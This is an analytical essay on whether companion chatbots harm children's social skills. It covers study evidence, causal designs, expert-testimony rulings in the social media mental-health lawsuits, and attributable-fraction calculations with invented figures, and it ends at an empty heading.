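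Young adults without a diagnosis may also benefit. *Human 2.0?* describes an experiment in which college students talked to an AI agent about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who had talked about social interactions reported more contact with people the next day and responded faster in a conversation with a stranger two days later. In a separate four-week experiment, people who took an AI-delivered social skills course felt more confident socially than a group that had no training.

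The only trials here that measured children's social skills tested training tools, and they found improvement. These tools are very different from companion chatbots. They set exercises and encourage users to interact with other people, while Character.AI gives a teenager a character to talk to for as long as she likes. Still, the trials show that chatbots need not weaken social skills, so it is risky for a plaintiff to blame "chatbots" in general.

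| Study | Participants | Main outcomes | Social skills measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Adults | Loneliness, time with people, dependence, compulsive use | No |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika users and word-game players | Loneliness, social health, relationships | Not directly |
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT users | Loneliness, time with people | No |
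| Folk and Dunn | Adults | Isolation, social connection | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adults | Well-being, time with people | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Adolescents | Depression, anxiety, AI dependence | No |
| *Teens, Tech, and Talk* | Adolescents | Feelings after chatting | No |
| Uppsala experiment | Children aged 6 and 8 | Choice of whom to ask | No |
| Training trials by Voss and by Panda | Autistic children | Social behavior and abilities | Yes |

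### Do lonely children seek out chatbots?

Common Sense Media found loneliness among 54% of children who used AI daily and 33% of those who rarely or never used it. This gap could appear even if chatbots had not made any child lonely.

Suppose that 414 of 1,000 children were already lonely before any of them used a chatbot. Lonely children have more reason to try one, so 216 of them (52%) become daily users, compared with 184 of the other 586 (31%). Of the 400 daily users, 216 (54%) are lonely, compared with 198 (33%) of the remaining 600 children. The 54% and 33% match the survey's percentages, even though the chatbot has had no effect on anyone in this example.

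The opposite explanation fits the survey equally well. The result would have been the same if a third of the children in each group had been lonely at the start and daily chatbot use had then made another 84 of the 400 users lonely. *I am here for you* provides some support for the idea that vulnerable children seek out chatbots. It found that a chatbot with a warm, personal manner appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents.

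A third factor could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Such a child might struggle with friends whether or not she had a chatbot.

To separate the two directions, researchers can measure skills and chatbot use in the same children every year and estimate two equations together:

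- skill next year = a × skill now + b × chatbot use now
- chatbot use next year = c × chatbot use now + d × skill now

If b is negative, children who use chatbots more later fall behind others who started at the same skill level. If d is negative, children with weaker skills later use chatbots more. Both can be true, as Folk and Dunn found for isolation. Asking people in a single survey how long they have used a chatbot is no substitute for surveying them repeatedly, as *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out. Even yearly data can mislead if abuse at home steadily weakens a child's skills and also drives her to the chatbot. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each child with her own average, which removes the influence of circumstances that stay the same. They still can't rule out the influence of something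 that changed at the same time as her chatbot use, such as a divorce.

Random assignment deals with this better, because it gives both groups about the same number of children who are lonely or whose parents are divorcing. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers give ten-year-olds a romantic chatbot companion, but researchers could ask children who already use chatbots daily to stop. In the hypothetical state, they might pay a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers to give up chatbots for a school year. Teachers who do not know which children stopped would then rate everyone's social skills. The children who stopped should finish the year with higher ratings than the others if chatbots had been holding their skills back, and with similar ratings if loneliness had merely led children to use chatbots.

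To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, such a trial would need about 2,300 children in each group, as before. If half of the children who promised to stop secretly carried on, the difference between the groups would halve, and the trial would need four times as many children, about 9,200 in each group.

Friendships between participants could also make a trial underestimate the effect. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from people to a chatbot, the people around her lose company too. If a girl stops using her chatbot and calls her friend again, the friend may also get better at handling conflict, even if he is in the group assigned to keep using chatbots. Assigning whole schools would reduce this problem, but pupils at the same school resemble each other, so the trial would need even more children.

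A trial in which children stop using chatbots also measures recovery, and a child who failed to learn certain skills at eleven may not catch up within a year. Researchers could instead recruit families who are about to allow a first chatbot and ask a random half to wait. That would test directly whether early use slows development, though it would take years.

### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He did not intend them to be scored as a checklist. Judged by these considerations, the claim that companion chatbots weaken children's social skills is a credible hypothesis, but there is almost no direct evidence for it, well short of what would establish general causation. The evidence that AI assistants reduce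 contact between people is stronger, but it comes mainly from one two-week trial.

Hill began with the strength of the association. He noted that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, a difference too large for most other explanations to account for. In Common Sense Media's survey, daily users were only about 1.6 times as likely to be lonely as rare users and non-users, and differences in family life could easily explain that. There is no good estimate of how strongly companion chatbot use is associated with social skills.

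Consistency means that different researchers find the same thing in different places and with different methods. Surveys fairly often link heavy or emotional chatbot use to loneliness, but most have the weakness of relying on the same person to report both her chatbot use and her feelings. Results from experiments are less consistent. Giving up AI reduced loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial, but three weeks of Replika had no overall effect.

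Specificity is greatest when an exposure leads to one particular harm that has few other causes. The link between companion chatbots and poor social skills has low specificity, because children fall behind socially for many reasons, and people who used AI mainly for work also had more human contact after they stopped using it. Hill warned against overemphasizing specificity, since one exposure can cause several diseases.

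The cause must also come before the effect. Huang and colleagues found that depression and anxiety came before dependence on AI, while Folk and Dunn found some evidence that isolation both precedes and follows AI use. None of these studies measured children's social skills before the children started using companion chatbots, so it is unknown whether weaker social skills come before or after chatbot use.

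If a chatbot causes harm, more use should generally cause more harm, a pattern Hill called a biological gradient. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users fared worse, but the users chose how much to chat, and the same gradient would appear if the loneliest people chatted the most. A gradient would be far more convincing in a trial that assigned different amounts of use.

The strongest part of the case that chatbots harm children's social skills is its plausibility. Children learn to handle disagreement partly by disagreeing with one another, and the experiments on flattering AI suggest one way a chatbot could interfere with this. But plausible effects are easy to think of, and it is just as plausible that a shy boy gains confidence by rehearsing with a chatbot.

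Hill's coherence criterion requires that a causal explanation not conflict with what else is known. Nothing known rules the claim out, but little supports it either, since the small declines measured so far were in children too young to have used chatbots much. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, in which 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. At least 26% therefore had both, which is nearly four in five of those with a companion. So most young people with AI companions still have friends, though they may handle quarrels with friends badly.

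Hill's eighth consideration was experiment, by which he mainly meant testing whether removing the suspected cause reduces the harm. Zhao and colleagues' trial is a good example of this method and the best reason to take displacement seriously. Researchers now need to repeat it with teenagers who use companion chatbots, run it for much longer than two weeks, and measure how the teenagers handle disagreement.

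The last kind of evidence is analogy, most obviously with social media. Scientists still dispute how much social media harms adolescents' mental health. It also differs from a chatbot in that it usually involves another person who can take offense, which matters for learning to handle conflict.

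## Getting the science accepted in court

Even if scientists still disagree about social media, a judge has to decide before trial which of them a jury will hear. Companies accused of a new kind of harm usually ask the judge to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, and if the judge agrees, the case may end. One federal court excluded the experts who blamed the cholesterol drug Lipitor for diabetes and did not let patients testify that it had caused theirs. The court later ruled for the drug's maker, Pfizer, without a trial, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress*.

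The closest precedent for chatbots is the litigation against Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google's YouTube over young people's mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the cases brought by young users and their parents in California's state courts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases, whose plaintiffs include school districts and dozens of states. The two judges ruled on much the same research under different legal standards.

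### Rule 702 and the Sargon standard

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert testify in federal court if the opinion would help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether it has passed peer review, the method's error rate, and whether other scientists accept it.

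Since an amendment in December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The drafting committee explained that many courts had wrongly left juries to decide whether an expert had enough data and had applied the method properly.

California's standard for admitting expert testimony comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (Clough, 2025) likens it to the federal standard. A judge must exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it relies on the kind of material experts could not reasonably rely on, or if that material does not support the expert's reasoning. But the judge may not choose between competing experts or resolve a scientific controversy.

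In *Social Media Cases* (2025), her Los Angeles Superior Court ruling on the social media experts, Kuhl discussed two appeals that show where courts draw the line between admissible and inadmissible expert testimony. In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an expert concluded that diesel exhaust had probably contributed to a railway worker's lymphoma, although no study had linked the two. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the first victims of a new hazard should not lose their day in court just because researchers have not finished studying it.

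In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert concluded from a single clinical trial that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and the expert admitted that it could have been due to chance. He also left out studies of patients that had found no link. The appeal court upheld the exclusion of his testimony. An expert in California can therefore draw conclusions that go beyond the published studies, but cannot base them on one doubtful result.

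Judges do exclude experts under *Sargon*. In December 2025, a California judge excluded two experts in a lawsuit over whether heavy metals in baby food caused a boy's neurological injuries (Mealey's, *Experts Connecting Metal In Baby Food To ASD/ADHD Out In California Case*, 2025).

### The dispute over social media and mental health

Jean Twenge, a San Diego State University psychologist and one of the plaintiffs' experts, and Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation* (2024), argue that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression. They base part of their case on timing, because depression rose in the same years that smartphones and social media became part of most teenagers' daily lives. In a large annual US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to about 23% in 2019. In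 her report for the Los Angeles Superior Court, Twenge argued that no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well.

They also point to surveys in which heavier users are less happy. The pediatrician Dimitri Christakis, another of the plaintiffs' experts, cited a survey of American high school students in which frequent users of social media had a 35% higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21% higher risk of seriously considering suicide. He acknowledged that sadness might lead to social media use rather than result from it.

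Critics reply that the associations are tiny. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Twenge objects that they counted television, phone calls and owning a computer. For hours on social media alone, Orben and Przybylski reported a correlation of −0.056, or about 0.3% of the variation. Haidt puts the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20 for girls, or roughly 2% to 4% of the variation.

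Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature* in 2024. She argued that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and mostly found no effects or small, mixed ones. She also argued that studies over time suggest social media use is more a result of teenagers' troubles than a cause of them. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern for dependence on AI. Odgers's review has since become a court exhibit, attached to Sieff (2024), *Declaration of Adam Sieff*. Also attached is a study by Matti Vuorre and Przybylski that found no sign of widespread psychological harm as Facebook spread through 72 countries. A report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also concluded that the literature did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

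Facebook's gradual spread provides better evidence on cause and effect. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges over about two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This comparison controls for lasting differences between colleges and for trends that affected all of them. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job.

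The design also captures effects on a whole campus, including students who never joined Facebook, which helps in studying population-level harm. But the students in the study were older than the children in the lawsuits, and Facebook in 2004 had no "like" button or endless video feed.

Other researchers have paid people to quit social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that American adults who left Facebook for four weeks gained 0.09 standard deviations in well-being. In larger experiments before the 2020 election, users who quit for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those who quit for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.088, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch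 replied that Ferguson had mixed longer trials with ones of a week or less, in which people may still have been missing their apps.

These experiments mostly enrolled adults, who knew that they had quit. The experiments also removed people one at a time from a network that their friends still used. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss party invitations, but if her whole class quit, the invitations would go out some other way. Quitting experiments could therefore miss part of the harm that social media does to a group.

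The causal estimates for average users are mostly below 0.1 standard deviations, so much of the dispute is about what a small effect means. If scores follow a bell curve and every girl's mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, a depression rate of 12% would rise to about 14%, well short of 23%, though the increase could still include a great many girls. Twenge and Haidt can answer that today's platforms affect girls more than early Facebook affected students, but the college study cannot test that claim. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, argues in *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* that social media clearly contributes to some children's symptoms but is highly unlikely to make an average, healthy teenager mentally ill.

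### Why Kuhl admitted ten of eleven experts

On September 22, 2025, Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' eleven general causation experts testify. Nine of them may tell a jury that social media can damage mental health. The tenth, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, may testify that certain features encourage excessive use, but not that they can cause illness, because he lacks the training to make that link. Kuhl also barred two of the nine from testifying about what the companies knew or intended.

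Kuhl excluded Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves. Rubaek had not systematically reviewed the research, and she offered no method for concluding that features such as notifications cause self-harm. Kuhl reasoned that Rubaek's experience might qualify her to explain one patient's injury, but not to give an opinion on general causation.

The companies' broadest objection concerned Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They argued that no expert could separate harm done by a platform's design from harm done by the posts. One of the nine experts, the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, could not name a study that had shown people the same posts with different platform features. Kuhl answered that the experts had to show only that the design can cause harm and did not have to rule out harm from the posts.

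She added that studies that find harm regardless of what teenagers viewed tend to point to the design features that platforms share. That inference is weak, because a study that never recorded what teenagers watched cannot rule out that the videos caused the harm.

The companies also complained that the experts had lumped all the platforms together. Kuhl replied that the companies had offered no evidence that the platforms were too different to study as a group. Christakis had compared the platforms to cigarettes, which health officials warn against without testing each brand.

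Kuhl also allowed experts to combine many mental health problems. In 2023 a federal judge in New York had excluded experts who combined autism, ADHD and other conditions when arguing that the painkiller acetaminophen was to blame. But Kuhl noted that those plaintiffs sought compensation only for autism and ADHD, while the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of harms.

The judge left most of the remaining objections to cross-examination. The companies could tell jurors that many of the studies were single surveys, that psychiatry's diagnostic manual does not list "social media addiction", and that the National Academies disagreed with the experts. They could also confront the neuroscientist Eva Telzer with a 2025 paper in which she called the evidence on adolescents' well-being inconclusive.

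### The federal rulings and the 2023 amendment

Gonzalez Rogers also admitted much of the plaintiffs' general causation testimony, according to Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026). Law360's *In re* case page shows that in February 2026 she refused to exclude six experts on the disruption and costs that social media had allegedly caused in schools. They were due to testify for the Breathitt County, Kentucky, school district in the first federal bellwether trial.

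Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that on March 30 she excluded three opinions by two of the companies' own experts, so the companies could not present expert testimony that social media is harmless to children. Rule 702 applies to both sides, and saying that social media is harmless is a stronger claim than saying that it has not been proven harmful. Law360 reports that the companies settled the Breathitt case in May, so no jury heard any of these experts in that case. It also reports that in July she also refused to exclude a damages expert for 29 states suing Meta.

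Three lawyers at Hollingsworth criticize the decision to admit the plaintiffs' causation experts. The companies had argued that these experts stretched general research too far, neglected other explanations and failed to link specific features to specific harms. The lawyers contend that the judge should have decided for herself whether the testimony was reliable, as the 2023 amendment requires, and contrast her decision with recent cases in which courts examined experts' reasoning closely and excluded it. An earlier defense-side article, Law360's *Courts must stick to the science on digital addiction claims*, similarly questions "addiction" because the diagnostic manual does not recognize it.

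But the amendment's drafters also wrote that once a judge finds testimony admissible, further attacks affect only its weight, and that judges need not nitpick an expert's opinion. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that an expert may infer causation from a study even if its authors said they had not proved causation, because epidemiological studies find associations and scientists must then judge what those associations mean. The amendment also does not bind Kuhl, who was applying California law.

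Even so, the critics have identified a risk in reusing Kuhl's reasoning in federal court. She often ruled for the plaintiffs because the companies had failed to show that a method was unreliable, but Rule 702 puts the burden of showing reliability on the plaintiffs. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot in federal court would therefore need evidence that different chatbots are similar enough to study together.

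### What admission means

Kuhl decided only that the experts' methods were sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony. Under *Sargon*, a judge may not weigh the strength of the evidence, though the plaintiffs' lawyers said that the ruling "affirms the strength of the scientific evidence" (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*).

The companies could still argue that the evidence was insufficient, and did so the following month, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused to end the case without a trial. A jury could still have believed the companies' experts, or accepted that social media can harm children but not that it had harmed this plaintiff. The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube did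 not settle the scientific dispute, and Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the science behind the verdict is wrong.

### Which arguments would carry over to chatbots

Under *Garner*, chatbot plaintiffs in California would not need a published study that had already reached their expert's conclusion. Kuhl also let experts rely on the companies' internal documents, so an expert on chatbots could probably use a company's safety tests and usage records. The objection that other people's posts caused the harm applies poorly to chatbots, since the company's own product generates the replies.

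Grouping the products would be harder to defend, because a company that sells a homework helper could produce the kind of evidence that Kuhl found missing, starting with the trials in which AI training tools improved autistic children's social skills. An expert would do better to define the group by features, such as constant agreement or a romantic persona, and show which products had them.

An expert who claimed that chatbots weaken children's social skills would need new research on harm. Twenge could draw on trends, surveys, studies over time and experiments, many of them about adolescents' mental health, but this expert would have mainly studies of adults' loneliness. One who relied on Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial would risk having the testimony excluded, as happened to the expert in *Onglyza*. The judge in the acetaminophen case also remarked that the plaintiffs were not suing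 over a mere deficit in communication or self-regulation. A suit over social skills would be about such deficits, so the expert would need studies that had measured them.

Researchers could adapt the Facebook method to produce some of that evidence. If school districts in the hypothetical state allow a chatbot on school tablets in different years, researchers could compare changes in teachers' ratings in the early districts with changes in those still waiting. They could also study Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors by comparing 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it. However, many of the 17-year-olds may have switched to a rival. The comparison would also work best if someone had measured both groups' social skills before November 2025.

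## Calculating the share of harm due to a type of product

Even if studies like these showed that companion chatbots can weaken children's social skills, a court would not know how much of the trouble in the hypothetical state's schools was due to the chatbots. Epidemiologists answer such questions with the population attributable fraction, the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. Morton Levin published the usual formula in 1953 to estimate how much lung cancer was due to smoking.

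### The basic calculation

The figures in this example are invented. The state has 200,000 children aged 11 to 17, and 40% of them (80,000) use companion chatbots heavily. Teachers rate every child on a social skills scale. Among the heavy users, 15% score below a cut-off for serious difficulty, compared with 10% of the other 120,000 children, so the relative risk is 15/10 = 1.5.

Each group contains 12,000 children below the cut-off, for a total of 24,000 cases. At the other children's rate of 10%, the heavy users would have had 8,000 cases. Their remaining 4,000 cases are excess cases, which make up 4,000/24,000 = 16.7% of the total.

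The same steps give the general formula. Let N be the number of children, p the share exposed, r the rate of harm among the unexposed, and RR the relative risk.

- Cases if nobody were exposed: N × r
- Actual cases: N(1 − p)r + N × p × r × RR = N × r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]
- Excess cases: N × r × p(RR − 1)

Dividing the excess by the actual cases cancels N and r:

**attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]**

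With p = 0.4 and RR = 1.5, this is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7% again.

The 4,000 children can sound like a large or a small problem depending on whether they are described as a sixth of all cases, a third of the cases among heavy users, or 5% of heavy users. A plaintiff's lawyer would probably say that heavy use raises the risk by half, while the company's lawyer would point out that 95 of every 100 heavy users were either fine or would have struggled anyway.

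The invented figures are also rather high. In Robb's survey only 13% of teenagers used AI companions daily, and with p = 0.13 the fraction falls to 6.1%. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise from 10% to 15% below the cut-off means the average heavy user lost about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.1 in the earlier examples. A loss of 0.1 would give a fraction of about 7%, or 2.4% with Robb's 13%.

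Sampling error alone leaves a wide range of possible values for the attributable fraction. If researchers estimated a relative risk of 1.5 from 630 heavy users and 630 other children, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2.0, and the attributable fraction could range from 4% to 29%.

The fraction describes a population rather than a product because it depends on how many people are exposed. The Office of the Surgeon General's *Eliminating Tobacco-Related Disease and Death* (2024) cites estimates that smoking caused 16.5% of cancer deaths in Utah in 2019 but 37.8% in Kentucky, where more people smoke. Similarly, a fraction calculated for children in one state might not apply in another, even if the chatbots were identical.

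### Which children the fraction counts

The 4,000 excess cases do not include every child a chatbot harmed. For example, chatbot use might put a girl below the cut-off at 12, when troubles at home would have put her there at 15 anyway. In a survey of 16-year-olds she is a case with or without the chatbot, so she adds nothing to the excess, even though the chatbot put her below the cut-off three years earlier. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warned about such problems when courts were beginning to rely on these figures. Epidemiologists therefore distinguish the excess fraction, which the formula estimates, from the etiologic fraction, which includes every case that the exposure helped to cause. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that researchers can never estimate the etiologic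 fraction directly, and that the excess fraction is best treated as a lower bound for it.

The excess is also a net figure. If chatbots pushed 6,000 children below the cut-off and lifted 2,000 shy children above it, the calculation would still give 4,000. A company could fairly ask a legislature to consider this net effect, but it would be a poor defense against claims from the 6,000 children harmed, since helping one child does not compensate another.

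The fraction compares the real population with one in which heavy use never occurred, so it is not an estimate of what would happen if the state banned companion chatbots tomorrow. Because lost skills may return slowly, a ban could leave most of the 4,000 below the cut-off for some time.

### Confounding and the adjusted relative risk

The basic calculation treats the whole gap between 10% and 15% as an effect of chatbots. Some of it probably reflects differences between the children. Suppose that half of the heavy users were already lonely before they ever used a chatbot, compared with a third of the other children, and that lonely children are four times as likely to fall below the cut-off. The state's 24,000 cases could then divide like this:

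| Group | Children | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, heavy users | 40,000 | 9,600 | 24% |
| Lonely, others | 40,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Not lonely, heavy users | 40,000 | 2,400 | 6% |
| Not lonely, others | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5% |

The totals are the same as before, but the relative risk within each group is only 1.2 (24/20 among lonely children and 6/5 among the rest). Without heavy chatbot use, the lonely heavy users would have had 8,000 cases instead of 9,600, and the other heavy users would have had 2,000 instead of 2,400. The true excess is 2,000 cases, and the true fraction is 8.3%, half the original estimate.

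Putting the loneliness-adjusted relative risk of 1.2 into Levin's formula gives a share of 0.08/1.08 = 7.4%, which is too low. The formula applies the 20% increase to the average child's risk, which would be 11% in this state without heavy chatbot use. But heavy users are lonelier than average, and their risk without chatbots would be 12.5%, so a 20% increase produces more cases among them than the formula gives.

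Olli Miettinen's version avoids the mistake by starting from the cases instead of the whole population:

**attributable fraction = share of cases who were exposed × (RR − 1)/RR**

Half of the 24,000 cases are heavy users, so the fraction is 0.5 × 0.2/1.2 = 8.3%, which is correct.

The error is common. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes it as a pitfall in cancer research, where studies nearly always adjust for at least age or sex. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction*, note that even the Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates the toll of major risks in every country, uses Levin's formula with adjusted risks. One reason is that published studies more often report the share of the population who were exposed than the share of cases who were. Ferguson and colleagues point out that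 researchers can calculate the share of cases from the share of the population if they also know the unadjusted relative risk. In the hypothetical state, the share of cases who were exposed is (0.4 × 1.5)/(1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Ferguson and colleagues give an example about high blood pressure in a population where inactive people are more likely both to have it and to fall ill. Levin's formula gives 18.4%, a modest error compared with the true answer of 20%. The error grows as confounding gets stronger, and it is larger relative to the true fraction when the exposure is rarer. If heavy users had been less lonely than other children, the formula would have overestimated the share instead.

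Miettinen's formula with a single relative risk also requires the relative risk to be the same for every kind of child. This is doubtful for chatbots, since dependence may harm a few attached users far more than the rest. In a second version of their example, Ferguson and colleagues assume that high blood pressure multiplies the risk by 1.5 in active people and by 3 in inactive people. With the overall relative risk of 2, the formula gives 34.6%, while the true fraction is 38.5%. The correct figure is the relative risk among the people who were exposed, which is 2.25 in this example, but published studies seldom report it.

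What a researcher adjusts for can matter more than which formula they use. The table assumes that the children were lonely before they started using chatbots. If chatbots had made some of them lonely, and loneliness had then damaged their social skills, adjusting for loneliness would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A company would therefore have reason to insist on the adjustment, and a plaintiff would have reason to oppose it. Only measurements of loneliness from before the children started using chatbots could show which came first.

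### Misreported use

Children and parents also misreport how much children use chatbots. If a quarter of the heavy users in the original figures, without the confounding, deny heavy use on the survey, it counts only 60,000 heavy users, 15% of whom are below the cut-off. The 20,000 who deny it are counted among the other 140,000 children and raise that group's rate to 10.7%. The relative risk drops to 1.4 and the fraction to 10.7%.

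Exaggerated reports of use distort the estimate less if they are unrelated to children's social skills. If 20,000 of the other children wrongly claim to be heavy users, the relative risk again drops to 1.4, but the share of apparent heavy users rises to 50%. The two errors cancel, and the fraction is still 16.7%. A researcher who is unsure how to define heavy use can therefore set a low threshold with little effect on the estimate, provided that the comparison group contains no heavy users.

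Errors are much worse if they depend on how the child is doing, for example if parents who blame a chatbot for their son's troubles overstate his hours. If one in ten of the 12,000 struggling children outside the heavy-use group is wrongly recorded as a heavy user, the fraction rises from 16.7% to 24.2%, even though only 1,200 of the state's 200,000 children are misclassified. Usage logs from the companies would largely prevent this error.

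### The choice of comparison

The calculation so far compares heavy users with all other children, combining those who never use a chatbot with those who use one a little. Suppose that 60,000 of the other children are light users, with 9.5% below the cut-off, and 60,000 are non-users, with 10.5% below it. Assuming these differences are causal, there would be 21,000 cases if no child used a chatbot, which gives an attributable fraction of 12.5%. If every child were a light user, there would be 19,000 cases, which gives a fraction of 20.8%.

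Epidemiologists usually compare the real population with one at the least risky level of exposure. Ferguson and colleagues explain that this level is zero for air pollution but not for blood pressure or salt. It is unknown whether the level is zero for chatbots, but the success of training tools in helping autistic children suggests that it may be above zero for some children.

Another comparison keeps the children's hours the same and changes the product. Suppose 12% of heavy users would fall below the cut-off, instead of 15%, if the chatbot sometimes disagreed with them and did not encourage them to stay. The existing design would be responsible for 3% of 80,000, or 2,400 cases, and the fraction would be 10%. Epidemiologists call this fraction a potential impact fraction. Researchers can estimate it with much the same methods, as in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Potential Impact Fraction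 and Population Attributable Fraction* (2022).

In a lawsuit, the comparison with a safer design is often the right one. If the law allows a company to offer a companion chatbot but not to make it needlessly harmful, the company should be held responsible for the 2,400 cases but not the other 1,600. The tobacco suits raised the same problem, since many people would have smoked even if the cigarette companies had been honest. But the harm avoidable through a safer design is the hardest figure to estimate, because it requires evidence about a product that may not exist yet. A company that had tested a safer version on some of its users would have the best data.

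### When the shares add up to too much

Products other than chatbots may also have contributed to the harm, and a state might sue social media companies over the same children. The attributable fractions for chatbots and social media can overlap.

Imagine 1,000 children who are heavy users of both chatbots and social media. Without either, 100 of them would fall below the cut-off. Chatbots alone would add 50 cases, as would social media alone, but the two together add 200, perhaps because a child with no calls or visits has nobody left to practice with. The total is therefore 300 cases.

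If chatbots had never existed, there would have been 150 cases among these children (the 100 plus the 50 from social media), so removing chatbots prevents 150 of the 300 cases, or 50%. The same is true of social media. The two shares add up to 100%, even though 100 children would have struggled without either product. Removing both products prevents only 200 cases, or 66.7%. Adding the shares counts 100 cases twice, because each of those cases required both products, so removing either one would have prevented it.

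Real causes can overlap even more. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) uses an older study of lung cancer in which the risk was 0.12% with neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Among people exposed to both, removing smoking would prevent 85% of the cases and removing asbestos would prevent 79%, which adds up to 164%.

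The usual remedy is to imagine removing the causes one after the other, in every possible order, and to average the results:

| Order of removal | Cases credited to chatbots | Cases credited to social media |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, then social media | 150 | 50 |
| Social media, then chatbots | 50 | 150 |
| Average | 100 | 100 |

Each row adds up to 200 cases, whatever the order. Averaged over the orders, each product accounts for 100 of the 300 cases, or 33.3%, and the remaining 100 are attributed to neither. Epidemiologists call this average, as a share of all cases, the average attributable fraction, which Eide and Gefeller introduced in 1995. In game theory, the average is the Shapley value, a rule for dividing what a group earns together among its members.

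This division is a convention about fairness, and nothing in the data shows that it is the correct one. The chatbot companies could correctly argue that their products would have added only 50 cases in a world without social media. The social media companies could answer, also correctly, that their products came first and added only 50 cases, and that chatbots then added another 150.

Splitting the overlap equally attributes 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to other causes. Splitting it in proportion to the risk each exposure adds alone would raise smoking's share to 58.5%. Luo and colleagues calculate that asbestos's share would be 56% to 57% under a rule that treats exposing workers to asbestos as more blameworthy than smoking. They leave the choice of rule to the law. Their calculations assume that neither exposure ever protects anyone, which is reasonable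 for asbestos but may be false for chatbots.

Sometimes the causes have a natural order. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) gives the example of diet, which affects blood pressure as well as stroke, so removing bad diets would also remove some high blood pressure. Similarly, if social media makes some children lonely and they turn to chatbots, there would be fewer heavy chatbot users without social media. A calculation that removed social media but left chatbot use unchanged would understate social media's share of the harm. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) proposes dividing the total according to the sequence instead of averaging. This is sensible if researchers know the sequence, but they don't know it for social media and chatbots.

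Shares can add up to too much even when no child belongs to two groups. Suppose that half of the 80,000 heavy users mostly want romance and half mostly want advice, with a relative risk of 1.5 for each. Putting each half into Levin's formula separately gives 0.1/1.1 = 9.1% for each, or 18.2% in total, instead of the 16.7% for all heavy users together. Each calculation leaves out the excess cases in the other half, so it divides by too small a total. Using one denominator for both groups gives 0.1/1.2 = 8.3% each, which adds up to the correct share before rounding.

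### Smoking as the model

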